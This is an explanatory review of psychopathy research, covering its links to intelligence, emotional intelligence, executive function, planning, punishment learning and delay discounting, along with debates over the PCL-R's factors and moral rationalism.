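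The students' psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to their cognitive abilities. Correlations for the inventory's total score ranged from −.08 with creative ability to .01 with analytical ability. The strongest correlation for self-centred impulsivity was −.12, with creative ability, and fearless dominance had no correlation larger than .06 in either direction. Correlations for coldheartedness, a separate scale for lack of empathy and remorse, ranged from −.02 to −.11, so students who scored high on it had about the same ability as their classmates.

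Students vary less in psychopathy than prisoners do, which can shrink a correlation. The researchers corrected for this, but the results barely changed. The pattern was also nearly the same in men alone, which is somewhat at odds with the sex difference in the pooled data.

Watts and colleagues then examined emotional intelligence, which means noticing emotions in oneself and others and using that information to guide one's actions. Psychologists measure it either with tasks that have better and worse answers or by asking people to describe themselves. Watts and colleagues used self-descriptions, collected with a 133-item questionnaire.

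Here the differences were much larger. Students high in self-centred impulsivity rated themselves lower on every part of the questionnaire, with correlations from −.32 to −.47. Those high in fearless dominance rated themselves higher on most parts, with correlations of up to .30. Coldhearted students reported being slightly better than average at coping with stress (.13) and adapting to circumstances (.08). They rated themselves lower only on the interpersonal part (−.22), which covers awareness of other people's feelings and the ability to form relationships.

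The pattern for coldhearted students fits the idea of an agent that manages its own feelings well and takes little interest in anyone else's. But it is weak evidence, because asking people how well they connect with others comes close to asking again whether they are cold. The questionnaire also overlaps heavily with ordinary personality traits such as extraversion, and most of the correlations fell below .2 once the researchers controlled for those traits. Among the men alone, the correlations nearly vanished, ranging from −.10 to .04.

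Other research on emotional intelligence is just as mixed. Watts and colleagues cite two studies in which people high in psychopathy did worse on aspects of it and one in which they did better, even after controlling for IQ. Impulsive and antisocial traits tend to go with lower scores, and interpersonal and affective traits with higher scores. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* describes the evidence on social intelligence, the skill of understanding and handling people, as almost non-existent.

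### Intelligence as a shield against antisocial behaviour

In 1982 the psychologist Alfred Heilbrun proposed that intelligence protects people high in psychopathy from acting on their traits, especially in violent crime. A bright person might, for example, foresee the punishment and hold back. Researchers test the idea by fitting an equation of this form:

antisocial behaviour = b₀ + b₁P + b₂I + b₃(P × I)

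P is psychopathy, I is intelligence, and b₃ is the coefficient on P × I. If intelligence is protective, b₃ is negative, so each extra point of psychopathy adds less antisocial behaviour in more intelligent people than in less intelligent ones.

Some studies have found that intelligence affects how strongly psychopathy is linked to crime. Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013), in *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, found this effect in 372 undergraduates, mainly for verbal intelligence. Watts and colleagues describe the effect as protective against common offences such as petty theft and drunk driving. They also cite Beggs and Grace, who followed sexual offenders and found that, among those high in psychopathy, the more intelligent ones were less likely to reoffend sexually.

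In other studies, Walsh and colleagues found no protective effect of intelligence, and Salekin and colleagues found no relation between IQ and offending among people high in psychopathy. Muñoz and colleagues, however, reported that higher intelligence was associated with more violent offending in this group, and Hampton and colleagues found that a high IQ raised the risk of offending in psychopathic youths.

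Watts and colleagues ran the test many times on their students, using several measures of intelligence and two outcomes, self-reported misconduct and trouble with the law. Most results were null. Where the link between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour was weaker in brighter students, the effect typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. For one scale, which measured a history of antisocial conduct, the link was stronger in brighter students. With so many tests, a few significant results in both directions are about what one would expect if intelligence made little difference.

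The studies may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Intelligent offenders may be caught less often, so a study that counts convictions can make intelligence appear to reduce offending when it doesn't. Self-reports avoid that problem, but people high in psychopathy may not answer honestly. Even if intelligence does reduce offending, the reason could be fear of being caught rather than concern for victims.

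### Whether the checklist measures the same thing at every level of IQ

Kim, Xu and Neumann (2024), in *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence*, address a related dispute over whether high psychopathy combined with low IQ makes violence especially likely. They call the evidence mixed and argue that researchers need to check how psychopathic traits are measured before they can firmly establish such a combined effect. Men with equally strong psychopathic traits should score the same on average, whatever their intelligence. If they don't, a correlation between score and IQ partly reflects how the scale works.

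The worry is reasonable. When other researchers compared prisoners with students on a short form of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, they could not show that the scale measured the same thing in both groups. Verbal ability can also affect scores on the PCL-R interview in several ways. A rater may give a fluent man a higher score for superficial charm than a man who speaks haltingly. Someone with an IQ of 70 may have no realistic long-term goals because he finds it hard to form them, and he gets the same two points as a clever man who doesn't try. The first effect would raise the correlation between intelligence and interpersonal scores, and the second would lower the correlation between intelligence and lifestyle scores, which is roughly the pattern in the pooled figures.

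The affective items may have the same weakness. An articulate man can convincingly describe remorse he doesn't feel, and an inarticulate man who does feel it may seem indifferent. Case records can't easily correct this, since they seldom contain much about feelings. If this happens often, it would produce some of the negative correlation between callousness and IQ, and the correlation would be stronger for verbal tests than for non-verbal ones. The pooled correlations for the affective facet are −.18 with verbal IQ and −.12 with non-verbal IQ. The difference is in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance. The students in Watts's sample rated their own coldheartedness, without an interviewer, and its correlation with vocabulary was only −.06. That also fits the explanation, although students differ from prisoners in many other ways.

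## Planning, self-control and the weight given to the future

Someone can score well on an intelligence test and still struggle to hold back an impulse or finish a plan. Psychologists study these abilities mostly with tests of executive function. They usually treat planning as an executive function that draws on three others: inhibition, shifting between tasks and working memory.

### The tasks

In a go/no-go task, letters appear one at a time on a screen, and the person presses a button for every letter except one, such as X. Most letters require a press, so pressing becomes a habit, and each press on an X counts as a failure of inhibition.

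The stop-signal task measures how quickly people can cancel a movement they have already begun. Delfin, Andiné and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, gave it to young Swedish prisoners. An arrow points left or right, and the person presses the matching button unless a tone sounds just after the arrow appears. The later the tone, the harder it is to stop. The computer adjusts the delay until the person succeeds about half the time, and the researchers then calculate how long he needs to cancel a press. The prisoners needed about a fifth of a second.

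Tower tasks test planning. The screen shows two arrangements of coloured balls, and the person moves the balls in one until it matches the other. Each puzzle has a minimum number of moves, up to five in the Swedish study, and the examiner encourages people not to start until they feel confident they can solve the whole puzzle. Researchers count the puzzles solved in the minimum number of moves and time the pause before the first move.

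The best-known test of shifting is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and learns only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct answers the examiner changes the rule without warning, and people who shift poorly keep using the old one. In working-memory tasks, people repeat a string of digits backwards, or search a set of boxes for tokens while remembering where they have already looked.

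No task measures one ability alone. A tower puzzle requires memory and restraint as well as planning, so a low score doesn't show which ability is weak. Psychologists call tasks like this "cool" because they involve little emotion and little depends on the result. "Hot" tasks add rewards, punishments or emotion. Maes and Brazil (2013) point out in *No clear evidence for a positive association* that when a hot task also involves learning, the score depends partly on how strongly a person reacts to gains and losses.

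### Pooled results

*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart et al., 2024) combined 50 studies of 5,694 adults from 12 countries. Thirty tested offenders and 20 included people from the community. About three quarters of the participants were men. The analysis covers only cool tasks.

The table gives the results as d, where a negative number means that people higher in psychopathy did worse. An asterisk marks a figure whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero. The Factor 1 and Factor 2 columns cover every instrument, because Burghart et al. sorted the scales of each questionnaire under whichever PCL-R factor they resembled. The last three columns use only the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure and the revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory, whose coldheartedness scale counts here as meanness.

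| Tasks | Total psychopathy | Factor 1 type | Factor 2 type | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23* | −0.06 | −0.25* | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.29* |
| Inhibition | −0.20* | −0.07 | −0.23* | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.29* |
| Planning | −0.50* | −0.12 | −0.44* | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.46* |
| Shifting | −0.12 | 0.15* | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Working memory | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.24* | 0.27* | −0.05 | −0.34* |

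The deficit is largest in planning, where a d of 0.50 would equal 7.5 points on an IQ scale. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of the high-psychopathy group would plan better than the average person in the comparison group. For all tasks combined, about 41 per cent would score above the comparison group's average.

The planning result rests on only 11 studies, and the deficits were larger in the smaller studies. That pattern usually means that small studies with weak results were not published, and Burghart et al. conclude that the true planning deficit is probably smaller than half a standard deviation. They describe the executive deficits in psychopathy as small overall and not a key feature of the condition.

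The deficits are associated with disinhibition and an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Meanness, the trait closest to a lack of concern for others, is almost unrelated to performance on any kind of task. For planning, the best estimate from five studies is that callous people do about as well as anyone else, though the interval, −0.42 to 0.20, is wide enough to include a moderate deficit.

The division between the two factors is less clear in studies that used the PCL-R and similar scales. Across only three such studies, the planning deficit is −0.39 for Factor 1 and −0.52 for Factor 2. The similarity may arise partly because the two factors are correlated, so a deficit specific to Factor 2 will also appear under Factor 1 unless researchers control for Factor 2.

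The results in the questionnaire columns probably exaggerate the link between disinhibition and poor planning, because someone who admits on one questionnaire to acting without thinking is likely to admit it on another. The largest planning study on the list, with 501 people, used a rating inventory of everyday behaviour instead of a puzzle.

Burghart et al. also found larger deficits in samples with more women, except in working memory. They suggest that women high in psychopathy are less emotionally stable than men high in psychopathy, but few of the studies included many women.

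Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, looked only at go/no-go and stop-signal tasks. Across 17 studies and 1,394 people, psychopathy correlated at −.14 with inhibition, equivalent to a d of about −0.29, which is close to the figure in the table. They too doubt that poor inhibition should count as a defining feature of psychopathy. They found no significant difference between the trait dimensions, or between men and women. Burghart et al. had 29 studies of inhibition and a wider range of tasks, so they had a better chance of detecting such differences, but the disagreement means that the division between the factors is likely but not settled.

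Some psychologists have suggested that people high in Factor 1 have better executive function than average. This is somewhat plausible, because manipulating others takes planning and flexibility, and a person who feels little has fewer emotions competing for attention. In 2013, Maes and Brazil searched for direct evidence and found 11 articles covering 721 people. Only two of the articles tested planning. A small majority of the 11 reported a positive association, but most of the associations were not significant, and Maes and Brazil drew no firm conclusion. The later pooled figures support only a slight advantage, and only in shifting.

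### Two prison samples

Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, tested 811 men in American prisons and a secure treatment centre, a far larger sample than most in the pooled analysis. Their average PCL-R score was 22.3. The men took a tower test, a verbal fluency test (listing as many words as possible that begin with a given letter), a test of explaining proverbs, and two versions of the Stroop task, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink and the person has to name the ink colour.

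For each test, the researchers put all four facets into one equation to show what each predicts when the others stay fixed. Men with higher interpersonal scores did better on everything except the tower test. The effect was strongest for fluency, where each extra point on the facet went with 0.445 more points on the test. A man with the maximum facet score of 8 would be expected to score about 3.6 points higher than a man with 0, slightly more than one standard deviation. Some of this may come from raters scoring fluent men as charming. Men with higher antisocial scores did worse on the Stroop versions and on proverbs.

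No facet predicted the tower score after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. The equation predicts that a man with the maximum score on the affective facet would do only about a seventh of a standard deviation worse than a man who scores zero, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The margin of error excludes a gap much larger than half a standard deviation. This is some of the best evidence that callousness in itself has little effect on the ability to solve a planning puzzle. The traits explained little of the variation on any test, from about 1 per cent for the tower to 7 per cent for fluency.

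Delfin and colleagues measured how long 214 prisoners paused before starting puzzles, as well as how many they solved. The men were aged 18 to 25 and had all been convicted of violent or sexual offences. They paused for six seconds on average before starting a five-move puzzle. Men with higher lifestyle scores paused for less time, as did men with higher antisocial scores, though the evidence for the antisocial link was weak. Interpersonal scores were unrelated to the length of the pause.

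Callous, impulsive and antisocial men also solved slightly fewer puzzles. These correlations were statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a correlation and how well they fit none, slightly favoured none. The firm result is therefore that impulsive men started the puzzles sooner. Delfin and colleagues interpret this as an impulsive approach to planning, but warn that they did not time the later moves, so some men may have started early and planned as they went.

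Results from other tower studies conflict. According to Delfin and colleagues, one study of only 27 participants found that both PCL-R factors were associated with shorter planning times, Factor 1 more strongly. Another compared offenders who scored 25 or more on the PCL-R with those who scored 15 or less, and found no difference in planning time or success. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues found lower tower scores among prisoners high in Factor 2, but Rodriguez and colleagues could not confirm this link in a sample more than twice as large.

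### The choice of comparison group

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Relation Between Antisocial Behavior and Neuropsychological Measures* (Morgan and Lilienfeld, 2000) combined 39 studies of 4,589 people and found that, overall, antisocial groups scored 0.62 standard deviations below comparison groups on tests of executive function. The gap was 0.78 for delinquency and 0.94 for criminality, but only 0.25 for psychopathy, which is close to the pooled figure of 0.23 for psychopathy.

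Crime may not be more strongly linked to poor self-control than psychopathy is. Studies of criminals mostly compared them with ordinary people, whereas studies of psychopathy often compared psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners. Prisoners differ from the general public in schooling, drug use, head injuries and much else, and comparing prisoners with each other removes most of those differences. Morgan and Lilienfeld think the choice of comparison group may explain the apparent gap between crime and psychopathy.

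Go/no-go studies show the same effect on a small scale. *Prison brain?*, a review of executive function in prisoners, describes a study in which violent offenders did worse than other people (d = 0.8). Delfin and colleagues add that the number of errors in that study was unrelated to the offenders' psychopathy scores. A prisoner high in psychopathy may therefore have poorer self-control than the average person outside prison but about the same as other prisoners. The review also describes a second study that found no difference between violent offenders and controls. Most of the prisoners in that study had used violence deliberately, to get something, so they may have been less impulsive already.

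Findings for antisocial personality disorder are less consistent. Morgan and Lilienfeld's analysis found a deficit of only 0.08, based on two studies. Burghart et al. report that Jansen and Franse (2024), in *Executive functioning in antisocial behavior*, found deficits for this diagnosis about twice as large as those for psychopathy. The newer estimate draws on more recent research and fits better with the finding that disinhibited traits account for most of the deficit, since the diagnosis consists largely of disinhibited behaviour.

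That finding is somewhat circular, because impulsivity is itself a Factor 2 item and the tests partly confirm what the raters had already observed. It is more surprising that the tests and the ratings agree so weakly.

### Delay discounting

A person can solve every tower puzzle and still ruin himself by taking whatever is available today. Psychologists put a number on delay discounting by fitting people's choices between sooner and later sums to a simple equation:

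V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the amount on offer, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. If the offer is 100 dollars in 30 days, it is worth 100 / 1.3, or about 77 dollars, to someone with k = 0.01, and 100 / 2.5, or 40 dollars, to someone with k = 0.05. If both could have 50 dollars immediately instead, the first person would wait for the 100 and the second would take the 50.

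The equation also describes how people abandon their own plans. Suppose both offers are delayed by another 60 days, so the choice is between 50 dollars in 60 days and 100 dollars in 90. The steep discounter now values these at 12.50 and about 18 dollars, and he chooses to wait for the 100. Two months later the 50 dollars is available immediately, the 100 is still 30 days away, and he takes the 50 instead. His plan was sensible when he made it, and he reasoned correctly at each step. A tower puzzle would not reveal the problem, because it gives him no temptation to stop.

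Steep discounting would fit the lives of Cleckley's patients, but a life history isn't enough to estimate a discount rate (k). A man may leave a good job because he discounts next year's salary, because the work bores him, or because he never thought about next year. The cool tasks don't help distinguish between these explanations either, because they offer no reward to wait for.

Delfin and colleagues tentatively suggest that impulsive prisoners rush the first move of a puzzle because they want the small satisfaction of finishing it. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, also act impulsively, and some researchers think this reflects a desire for immediate reward. The comparison is speculative, and a direct test would have to offer prisoners real sums at real delays and take account of drug use. Hare has suggested that heavy drug use explains some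 of the apparent executive deficits in psychopaths, and it could also distort their discounting.

### Learning from punishment

Passive avoidance means learning not to do something that brings punishment. In a typical experiment, numbers appear on a screen one at a time. Pressing a button wins points for some numbers and loses points for others, and the player has to discover which are which. An omission error is failing to press for a number that wins points, and a passive avoidance error is pressing again for a number that has already lost the player points.

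Morgan and Lilienfeld cite work by David Lykken in 1957, and by Joseph Newman and his colleagues from the 1980s, in which psychopaths learned passive avoidance less well than other antisocial people. Most of the executive deficits shrink when researchers compare prisoners with one another rather than with law-abiding volunteers, but the deficit in passive avoidance remains. Learning to avoid punishment also has practical value, since a person who doesn't learn from losses will repeat damaging mistakes.

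One explanation is that people high in psychopathy feel punishment less. Another, proposed by Newman, is that once they are pursuing a goal, they fail to notice information outside that goal, including warnings. A player focused on winning points keeps pressing because they barely notice the losses. If Newman is right, people high in psychopathy should learn from warnings as well as anyone when they are already focused on them, and they should be unusually hard to distract.

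The evidence on distraction is mixed. In the large American sample, men with high Factor 1 scores did better on the Stroop task, in which people must ignore the written word. Maes and Brazil mention studies in which people with high Factor 1 scores also reported better control of their attention. But Newman and several colleagues gave Stroop tasks to 97 offenders and found no difference between the results of psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders.

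*Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 violent offenders with both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 28 with only the personality disorder, and 21 healthy people with no record of offending. The hot tasks included gambles and reversal learning, in which a choice that used to win begins to lose. Delfin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the deficits are similar in antisocial people with and without psychopathy. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of offender.

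### Inability or indifference

A person may score low on any of these tasks because he couldn't do better or because he didn't care about the points. Byrnes raises the second possibility in a comment on an online essay about psychopathy. He objects to the word "deficit", which suggests that something in the brain has broken. He says that if most people enjoy scary films and he doesn't, it doesn't follow that part of his brain is malfunctioning. A psychopath who wins fewer points in a passive avoidance game may have been giving up points to have fun. Even if the psychopath was trying to win, Byrnes strongly suspects that the same lack of aversion would put him ahead in some other game.

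Simple arithmetic supports that suspicion. Suppose a player meets a new number that is equally likely to win or lose 10 points. If he minds losses only half as much as he enjoys gains, he values a press at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, so he presses, and he will keep pressing for bad numbers longer than other players do. Now suppose each press is equally likely to win 15 points or lose 10, for an average gain of 2.5. A player who feels losses twice as strongly as gains values the press at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −2.5 and refuses. The player who barely minds losing accepts and, on average, finishes with more points. He values outcomes the same way in both games, so whether this looks like a defect depends on the rules.

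Morgan and Lilienfeld accept that poor scores may reflect low motivation or impulsivity rather than brain damage. Their own results for the Porteus Mazes, a pencil-and-paper test, give some support to this objection. The test produces one score for the hardest maze a person completes and another for careless errors, such as crossing lines or lifting the pencil. In the pooled studies, antisocial groups did 0.74 standard deviations worse than other people on carelessness but only 0.02 worse on difficulty. The difficulty figure comes from only three studies, and both figures describe antisocial groups in general, not people with psychopathy specifically.

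Testing conditions in prisons don't encourage effort. Delfin and colleagues assessed each prisoner over a full day and paid him 200 kronor, about 20 dollars, for taking part. The stop-signal task came last, and 53 men produced no usable results on it. Distraction, inconsistent effort or poor self-control can cause this. The researchers had to exclude these men, who may have been the most impulsive.

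Raising the stakes is the most direct way to tell whether people high in psychopathy lack ability or motivation. If they do as well as others when they want the reward, they have the ability. Berg and colleagues report that people high in psychopathy learn better from punishment when the stakes are higher, so part of their weakness in this kind of learning comes from low motivation. Researchers would have to repeat the test with planning and inhibition to know whether motivation also plays a part in those weaknesses.

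Indifference to points in a game can't by itself explain why these people lost jobs, money and years of freedom, which most of them presumably wanted. Byrnes could answer that they found the prospect of these losses only mildly unpleasant. That would attribute the losses to unusual preferences rather than a missing skill, but the result for the person is much the same.

The steep discounter who plans to wait and then takes the 50 dollars fails by his own standards. If people high in psychopathy often reverse their choices in this way and regret it, that could show that they lack something they would want to have, and don't just have unusual preferences. If they never regret it, Byrnes's description fits them better.

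### Laboratory scores and real plans

The tower tasks resemble long-term planning only loosely. The examiner supplies the goal, all the pieces are in view, and each puzzle takes only minutes. Someone planning a career or a fraud has to choose the goal, remember it for years, revise the plan when other people interfere, and turn down attractive alternatives.

In the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, 811 male prisoners averaged 10.1 on a tower test, a planning puzzle on which 10 is the average score for a person's age. Yet they averaged 6.1 out of 10 on the lifestyle facet, which reflects a good deal of disorganised living in their records. A good tower score is therefore weak evidence that someone can run his life. The near-zero result for callousness on the same test also leaves open how well callous people manage plans that last for years.

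Questionnaires come closer to everyday life. Delfin and colleagues mention earlier work in which the lifestyle and antisocial facets of psychopathy were associated with the parts of an impulsiveness questionnaire that cover acting without thinking and failing to plan ahead. This is unsurprising, since the facets and the questionnaire overlap in content.

Researchers can measure reoffending without relying on questionnaires. Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which poor executive function predicted later offences, and Delfin and colleagues cite one that followed boys of 14 to 16 with conduct disorder and found the same. These studies show that test scores help predict what people do months or years later. But reoffending is a crude measure of planning, because a man who planned his next crime well enough to escape detection would be recorded as not having reoffended.

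## Whether indifference to others and neglect of one's own future come apart

Impulsive people did worse than others on planning tests, but callous people did about as well as everyone else. If impulsiveness and callousness are separate traits, an agent could lack concern for others and still look after its own future. Studies of diagnosed psychopaths can't easily show this, because callousness alone isn't enough for the diagnosis.

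### What a score of 30 requires

Factor 1 contributes at most 16 points, so someone with the highest possible score for coldness, grandiosity and deceitfulness still needs 14 more to reach the usual cutoff of 30, and at least 10 of those must come from Factor 2. At the European cutoff of 25, the same person needs 9 more points, at least 5 of them from Factor 2.

Some Factor 2 items have little to do with self-control. Of the ten items listed in *Neuropsychology and the Criminal Responsibility of Psychopaths* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2017), five plainly concern it: need for stimulation, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility and poor behavioural controls. The other five are living off other people, early behavioural problems, juvenile delinquency, many kinds of crime, and losing parole or another conditional release. A person who scored zero on the first five could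 reach 30 only by scoring the maximum on every other item in the checklist. He would need a delinquent childhood, a varied criminal record, a revoked parole and a string of short marriages, all without being impulsive or irresponsible. Such a person is hard to imagine, so in practice a score of 30 requires poor self-control.

Conversely, a kind but reckless person who scored zero on Factor 1 and the maximum on every other item would total 24, one point below the European cutoff.

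The finding that diagnosed psychopaths neglect their own futures is partly a product of the diagnosis, because such neglect counts towards it.

### Whether crime belongs to the concept

Psychologists disagree about whether criminal behaviour is part of the definition of psychopathy. Skeem and Cooke (2010), in *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?*, argue that it is a correlate, something a psychopathic personality may lead to, and not a component.

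They mainly object that researchers have begun to treat the PCL-R as psychopathy itself rather than as one way of detecting it. They add that analysing how the checklist's items group together cannot reveal what psychopathy essentially is, because such an analysis can only sort the items that the designers put in. If a scale has several questions about crime, the analysis will probably find a crime group, whether or not crime belongs to the condition. They also worry that clinicians will come to see psychopathy as just a violent form of antisocial personality disorder.

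Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014), in *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, cite Robert Hare and Craig Neumann for the opposing view that antisocial behaviour is integral to psychopathy. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because defenders of the PCL-R mean antisocial behaviour in a broad sense, and some of them deny that criminality is central. There is a reasonable case for their position. A rater can't observe a lack of remorse directly and has to infer it largely from what a person has done, so a long history of harming people in many settings is some of the best evidence available. But the same history also fits someone who acts on impulse and feels remorse afterwards.

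The argument became bitter. Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, mentions reports that Skeem and Cooke's paper came out years late because Hare's lawyers had threatened to sue for libel.

The checklist would still measure poor self-control if the items about crime were removed. Without the antisocial facet and the two unattached items, it would have 13 items worth 26 points. No official cutoff exists for such a scale, but a cutoff in the same proportion as 30 out of 40 would be 19.5. Factor 1 supplies at most 16 points, so a person would need at least 4 more from the lifestyle facet, which includes impulsivity and irresponsibility.

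According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, Cooke and other colleagues went further in 2004, arguing that disinhibition, too, is only a correlate or a consequence of psychopathy. If that is right, a cold person with excellent self-control is a psychopath, even though he doesn't fit Cleckley's description, which includes poor judgement and the lack of any life plan. Neither definition establishes whether such people exist or how common they are.

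### How closely the two factors go together

Factor 1 and Factor 2 correlate at about .5. This is a substantial correlation, but it leaves plenty of room for exceptions.

If both factors follow bell curves and correlate at .5, someone two standard deviations above average on Factor 1 has an expected Factor 2 score of .5 × 2, or one standard deviation above average. Scores among such people vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − .5²), or 0.87. A below-average score on Factor 2 is therefore more than 1 / 0.87, or 1.15, of these smaller standard deviations below the expected score, and about 12 per cent of such people score that low. About 1 per cent score at least a full standard deviation below average, which makes them noticeably steadier than most people.

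These chances depend heavily on the correlation between the two factors. If it were .3, about 26 per cent of people this high on Factor 1 would be below average on Factor 2, compared with only 2.5 per cent if it were .7.

"Below average" also depends on whom the researchers tested. A prisoner who is slightly less impulsive than the average prisoner may still be more impulsive than most people outside prison. The 12 per cent therefore indicates how loosely the traits are connected, but it is not an estimate of how many people are both cold and prudent.

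Some of the correlation may come from the scoring. The same rater normally scores both factors from the same interview and file, and one event can count towards both. A father who abandons his children may score points for both lack of empathy and irresponsibility. If that happens often, the traits are less closely connected than the scores.

Personality research gives another reason to think that indifference to others and neglect of one's own future are separate. Many psychologists describe personality with five broad dimensions, including agreeableness (kindness and consideration) and conscientiousness (self-discipline, reliability and persistence). Lilienfeld and colleagues find broad agreement that psychopathy measures pick up low scores on both. They think psychopathy is a mixture of traits that need not be highly correlated, and they are sceptical of attempts to trace it to one cause,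 such as lack of fear, lack of empathy or under-arousal, which Byrnes tentatively favours. They suspect that most of these theories explain some of psychopathy and that none explains all of it.

Research on violence fits the idea that psychopathy is a mixture of separate traits. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Kennealy and colleagues found that scores for antisocial behaviour predicted violence about equally well at every level of the interpersonal and affective traits. If antisocial behaviour and these traits formed a single condition, one might have expected the combination to be especially dangerous.

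### Removing one factor from the other

Researchers who want to know what coldness does on its own often remove Factor 2 from Factor 1 statistically. With both scores in standard deviations from the average, the calculation is

leftover = Factor 1 − r × Factor 2

where r is the correlation between the factors. The leftover is the part of a person's Factor 1 score that his Factor 2 score does not predict.

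This can correct a misleading result. In the few studies of planning that used the PCL-R or similar scales, the deficit was −0.39 for Factor 1 and −0.52 for Factor 2. As correlations these are about −.19 and −.25. If the factors correlate at .5, the separate contribution of Factor 1, with Factor 2 constant, is

(−.19 − (−.25 × .5)) / (1 − .5²) = −.09

The same calculation gives −.21 for Factor 2. More than half of the apparent effect of coldness on planning disappears, because cold people in these studies also tended to be reckless. The original figures come from only three studies, so these numbers are rough.

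Separating the factors also helps when they are related to an outcome in opposite directions. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that interpersonal and affective traits are associated with less depression and vulnerability, while antisocial and impulsive traits are associated with more. These associations can cancel out in a total score, and a researcher may then conclude that psychopathy is unrelated to depression.

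The disadvantage is that the leftover score no longer describes a recognisable kind of person. A man who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on Factor 1 and 1 above on Factor 2 is callous and somewhat reckless. His leftover score is 1.5 − .5, or 1. A man who is exactly average on Factor 1 and 2 standard deviations below average on Factor 2 cares about people as much as most of us do and is extremely self-controlled. His leftover score is 0 + 1, also 1, so a study of "pure" Factor 1 treats the two men as equivalent.

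Removing one factor from the other also makes the scores less reliable. Suppose 17 per cent of the variation in each score is error, and the errors are independent. Subtracting half of Factor 2 from Factor 1 removes a good deal of its real variation and adds some of the error in Factor 2, so error grows to about 28 per cent of the remaining variation. Real effects then become harder to detect, and a researcher may take a weak result to mean that coldness has no effect.

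The most serious problem is that the subtraction assumes coldness and recklessness have no common cause. If they do have one, removing everything the factors share removes that cause too, and a near-zero result for what remains would show only that coldness from other sources doesn't harm planning. Researchers could better test for a common cause by looking for cold people who are not reckless and studying how they live.

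### The argument that one incapacity causes both

Some philosophers have argued that indifference to others and neglect of one's own future have a common cause in practical reason, the ability to work out what to do and then do it. Their interest comes from an old dispute between rationalists, who think moral judgement is a product of reason, and sentimentalists, who think it depends on feeling. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016) explain in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* that sentimentalists cite the psychopath as a rational person without morality, whose existence would refute rationalism. Rationalists, including Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett, question whether psychopaths are rational. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) concludes that rationalist accounts are compatible with the evidence brought against them. She follows Kant in thinking that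 the core moral motive is respect for reasons rather than empathy.

Acting out of concern for others resembles acting out of concern for one's own future, because in both cases the reason comes from outside one's present feelings. A woman whose teeth feel fine goes to the dentist because she will otherwise be in pain next year. She treats her future self's pain as a reason to act today. Someone who gives up a seat to a stranger on crutches is also responding to pain she doesn't feel.

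According to one argument, psychopaths can be moved only by what they want at the moment. They ignore their own future reasons in the same way that they ignore other people's, so on this account their ruined careers and their callousness result from the same defect. A related argument appeals to mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or the future. It holds that someone who can't do this has a poor grasp of what it is to be a person with a life, whether the life is his own or his victim's.

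*Responsibility status of the psychopath* claims more generally that the capacity to govern oneself rationally includes the capacity to understand moral considerations and act on them. Anyone who truly can't grasp moral reasons should therefore have broader defects in reasoning, and the paper argues that research on psychopaths strongly suggests they have such defects.

If this is right, psychopathy is weak evidence that a capable agent could lack concern for others, because in psychopathy that lack comes with a defect that also damages competence.

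The argument has a gap, though. A person has a connection to her future self that she doesn't have to a stranger. She may go to the dentist simply because she wants her whole life to go well, and that desire would make her prudent without giving her any interest in other people. To close the gap, the rationalist has to show that prudence comes from a general respect for reasons rather than from this desire. We can't settle this from people's experience of going to the dentist.

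### The learning experiments

Maibom uses laboratory evidence to argue that psychopaths are irrational. She starts from Kant's principle that whoever wants an end also wants the means that are indispensable to it and in his power. A man who wants to be in Rome tomorrow and knows he has to catch a train tonight is being irrational if he can catch it but doesn't intend to. Maibom argues that psychopaths violate this principle in experiments.

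In David Lykken's 1957 study, psychopaths were poor at learning to avoid punishment. Participants worked through a "mental maze" with 20 decision points, choosing among four levers at each. One lever was correct and led to the next point, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock.

In a card game devised by Newman and colleagues, players start with ten chips and may stop whenever they like. A face card wins a chip and a number card loses one. The chance of losing rises by 10 percentage points every ten cards, until winning is impossible. If it starts at 10%, a player who stops after 40 or 50 cards can expect to have about 30 chips, and one who plays all 100 can expect to have none. Psychopaths kept playing for longer than other people.

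In the Iowa gambling task, players draw from four decks. Ten draws from either bad deck win $1,000 in play money and lose $1,250, while ten draws from either good deck win $500 and lose $250. In some studies, psychopaths were more willing than other people to keep drawing from the bad decks. Maibom concludes that they fail to intend the means to something they want.

In their 2016 paper, Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the principle covers only means in a person's power, and that a means he hasn't noticed is not in his power in the relevant sense. A player who never realises that the good cards are running out doesn't know what the means to his end are, so he isn't refusing to take them.

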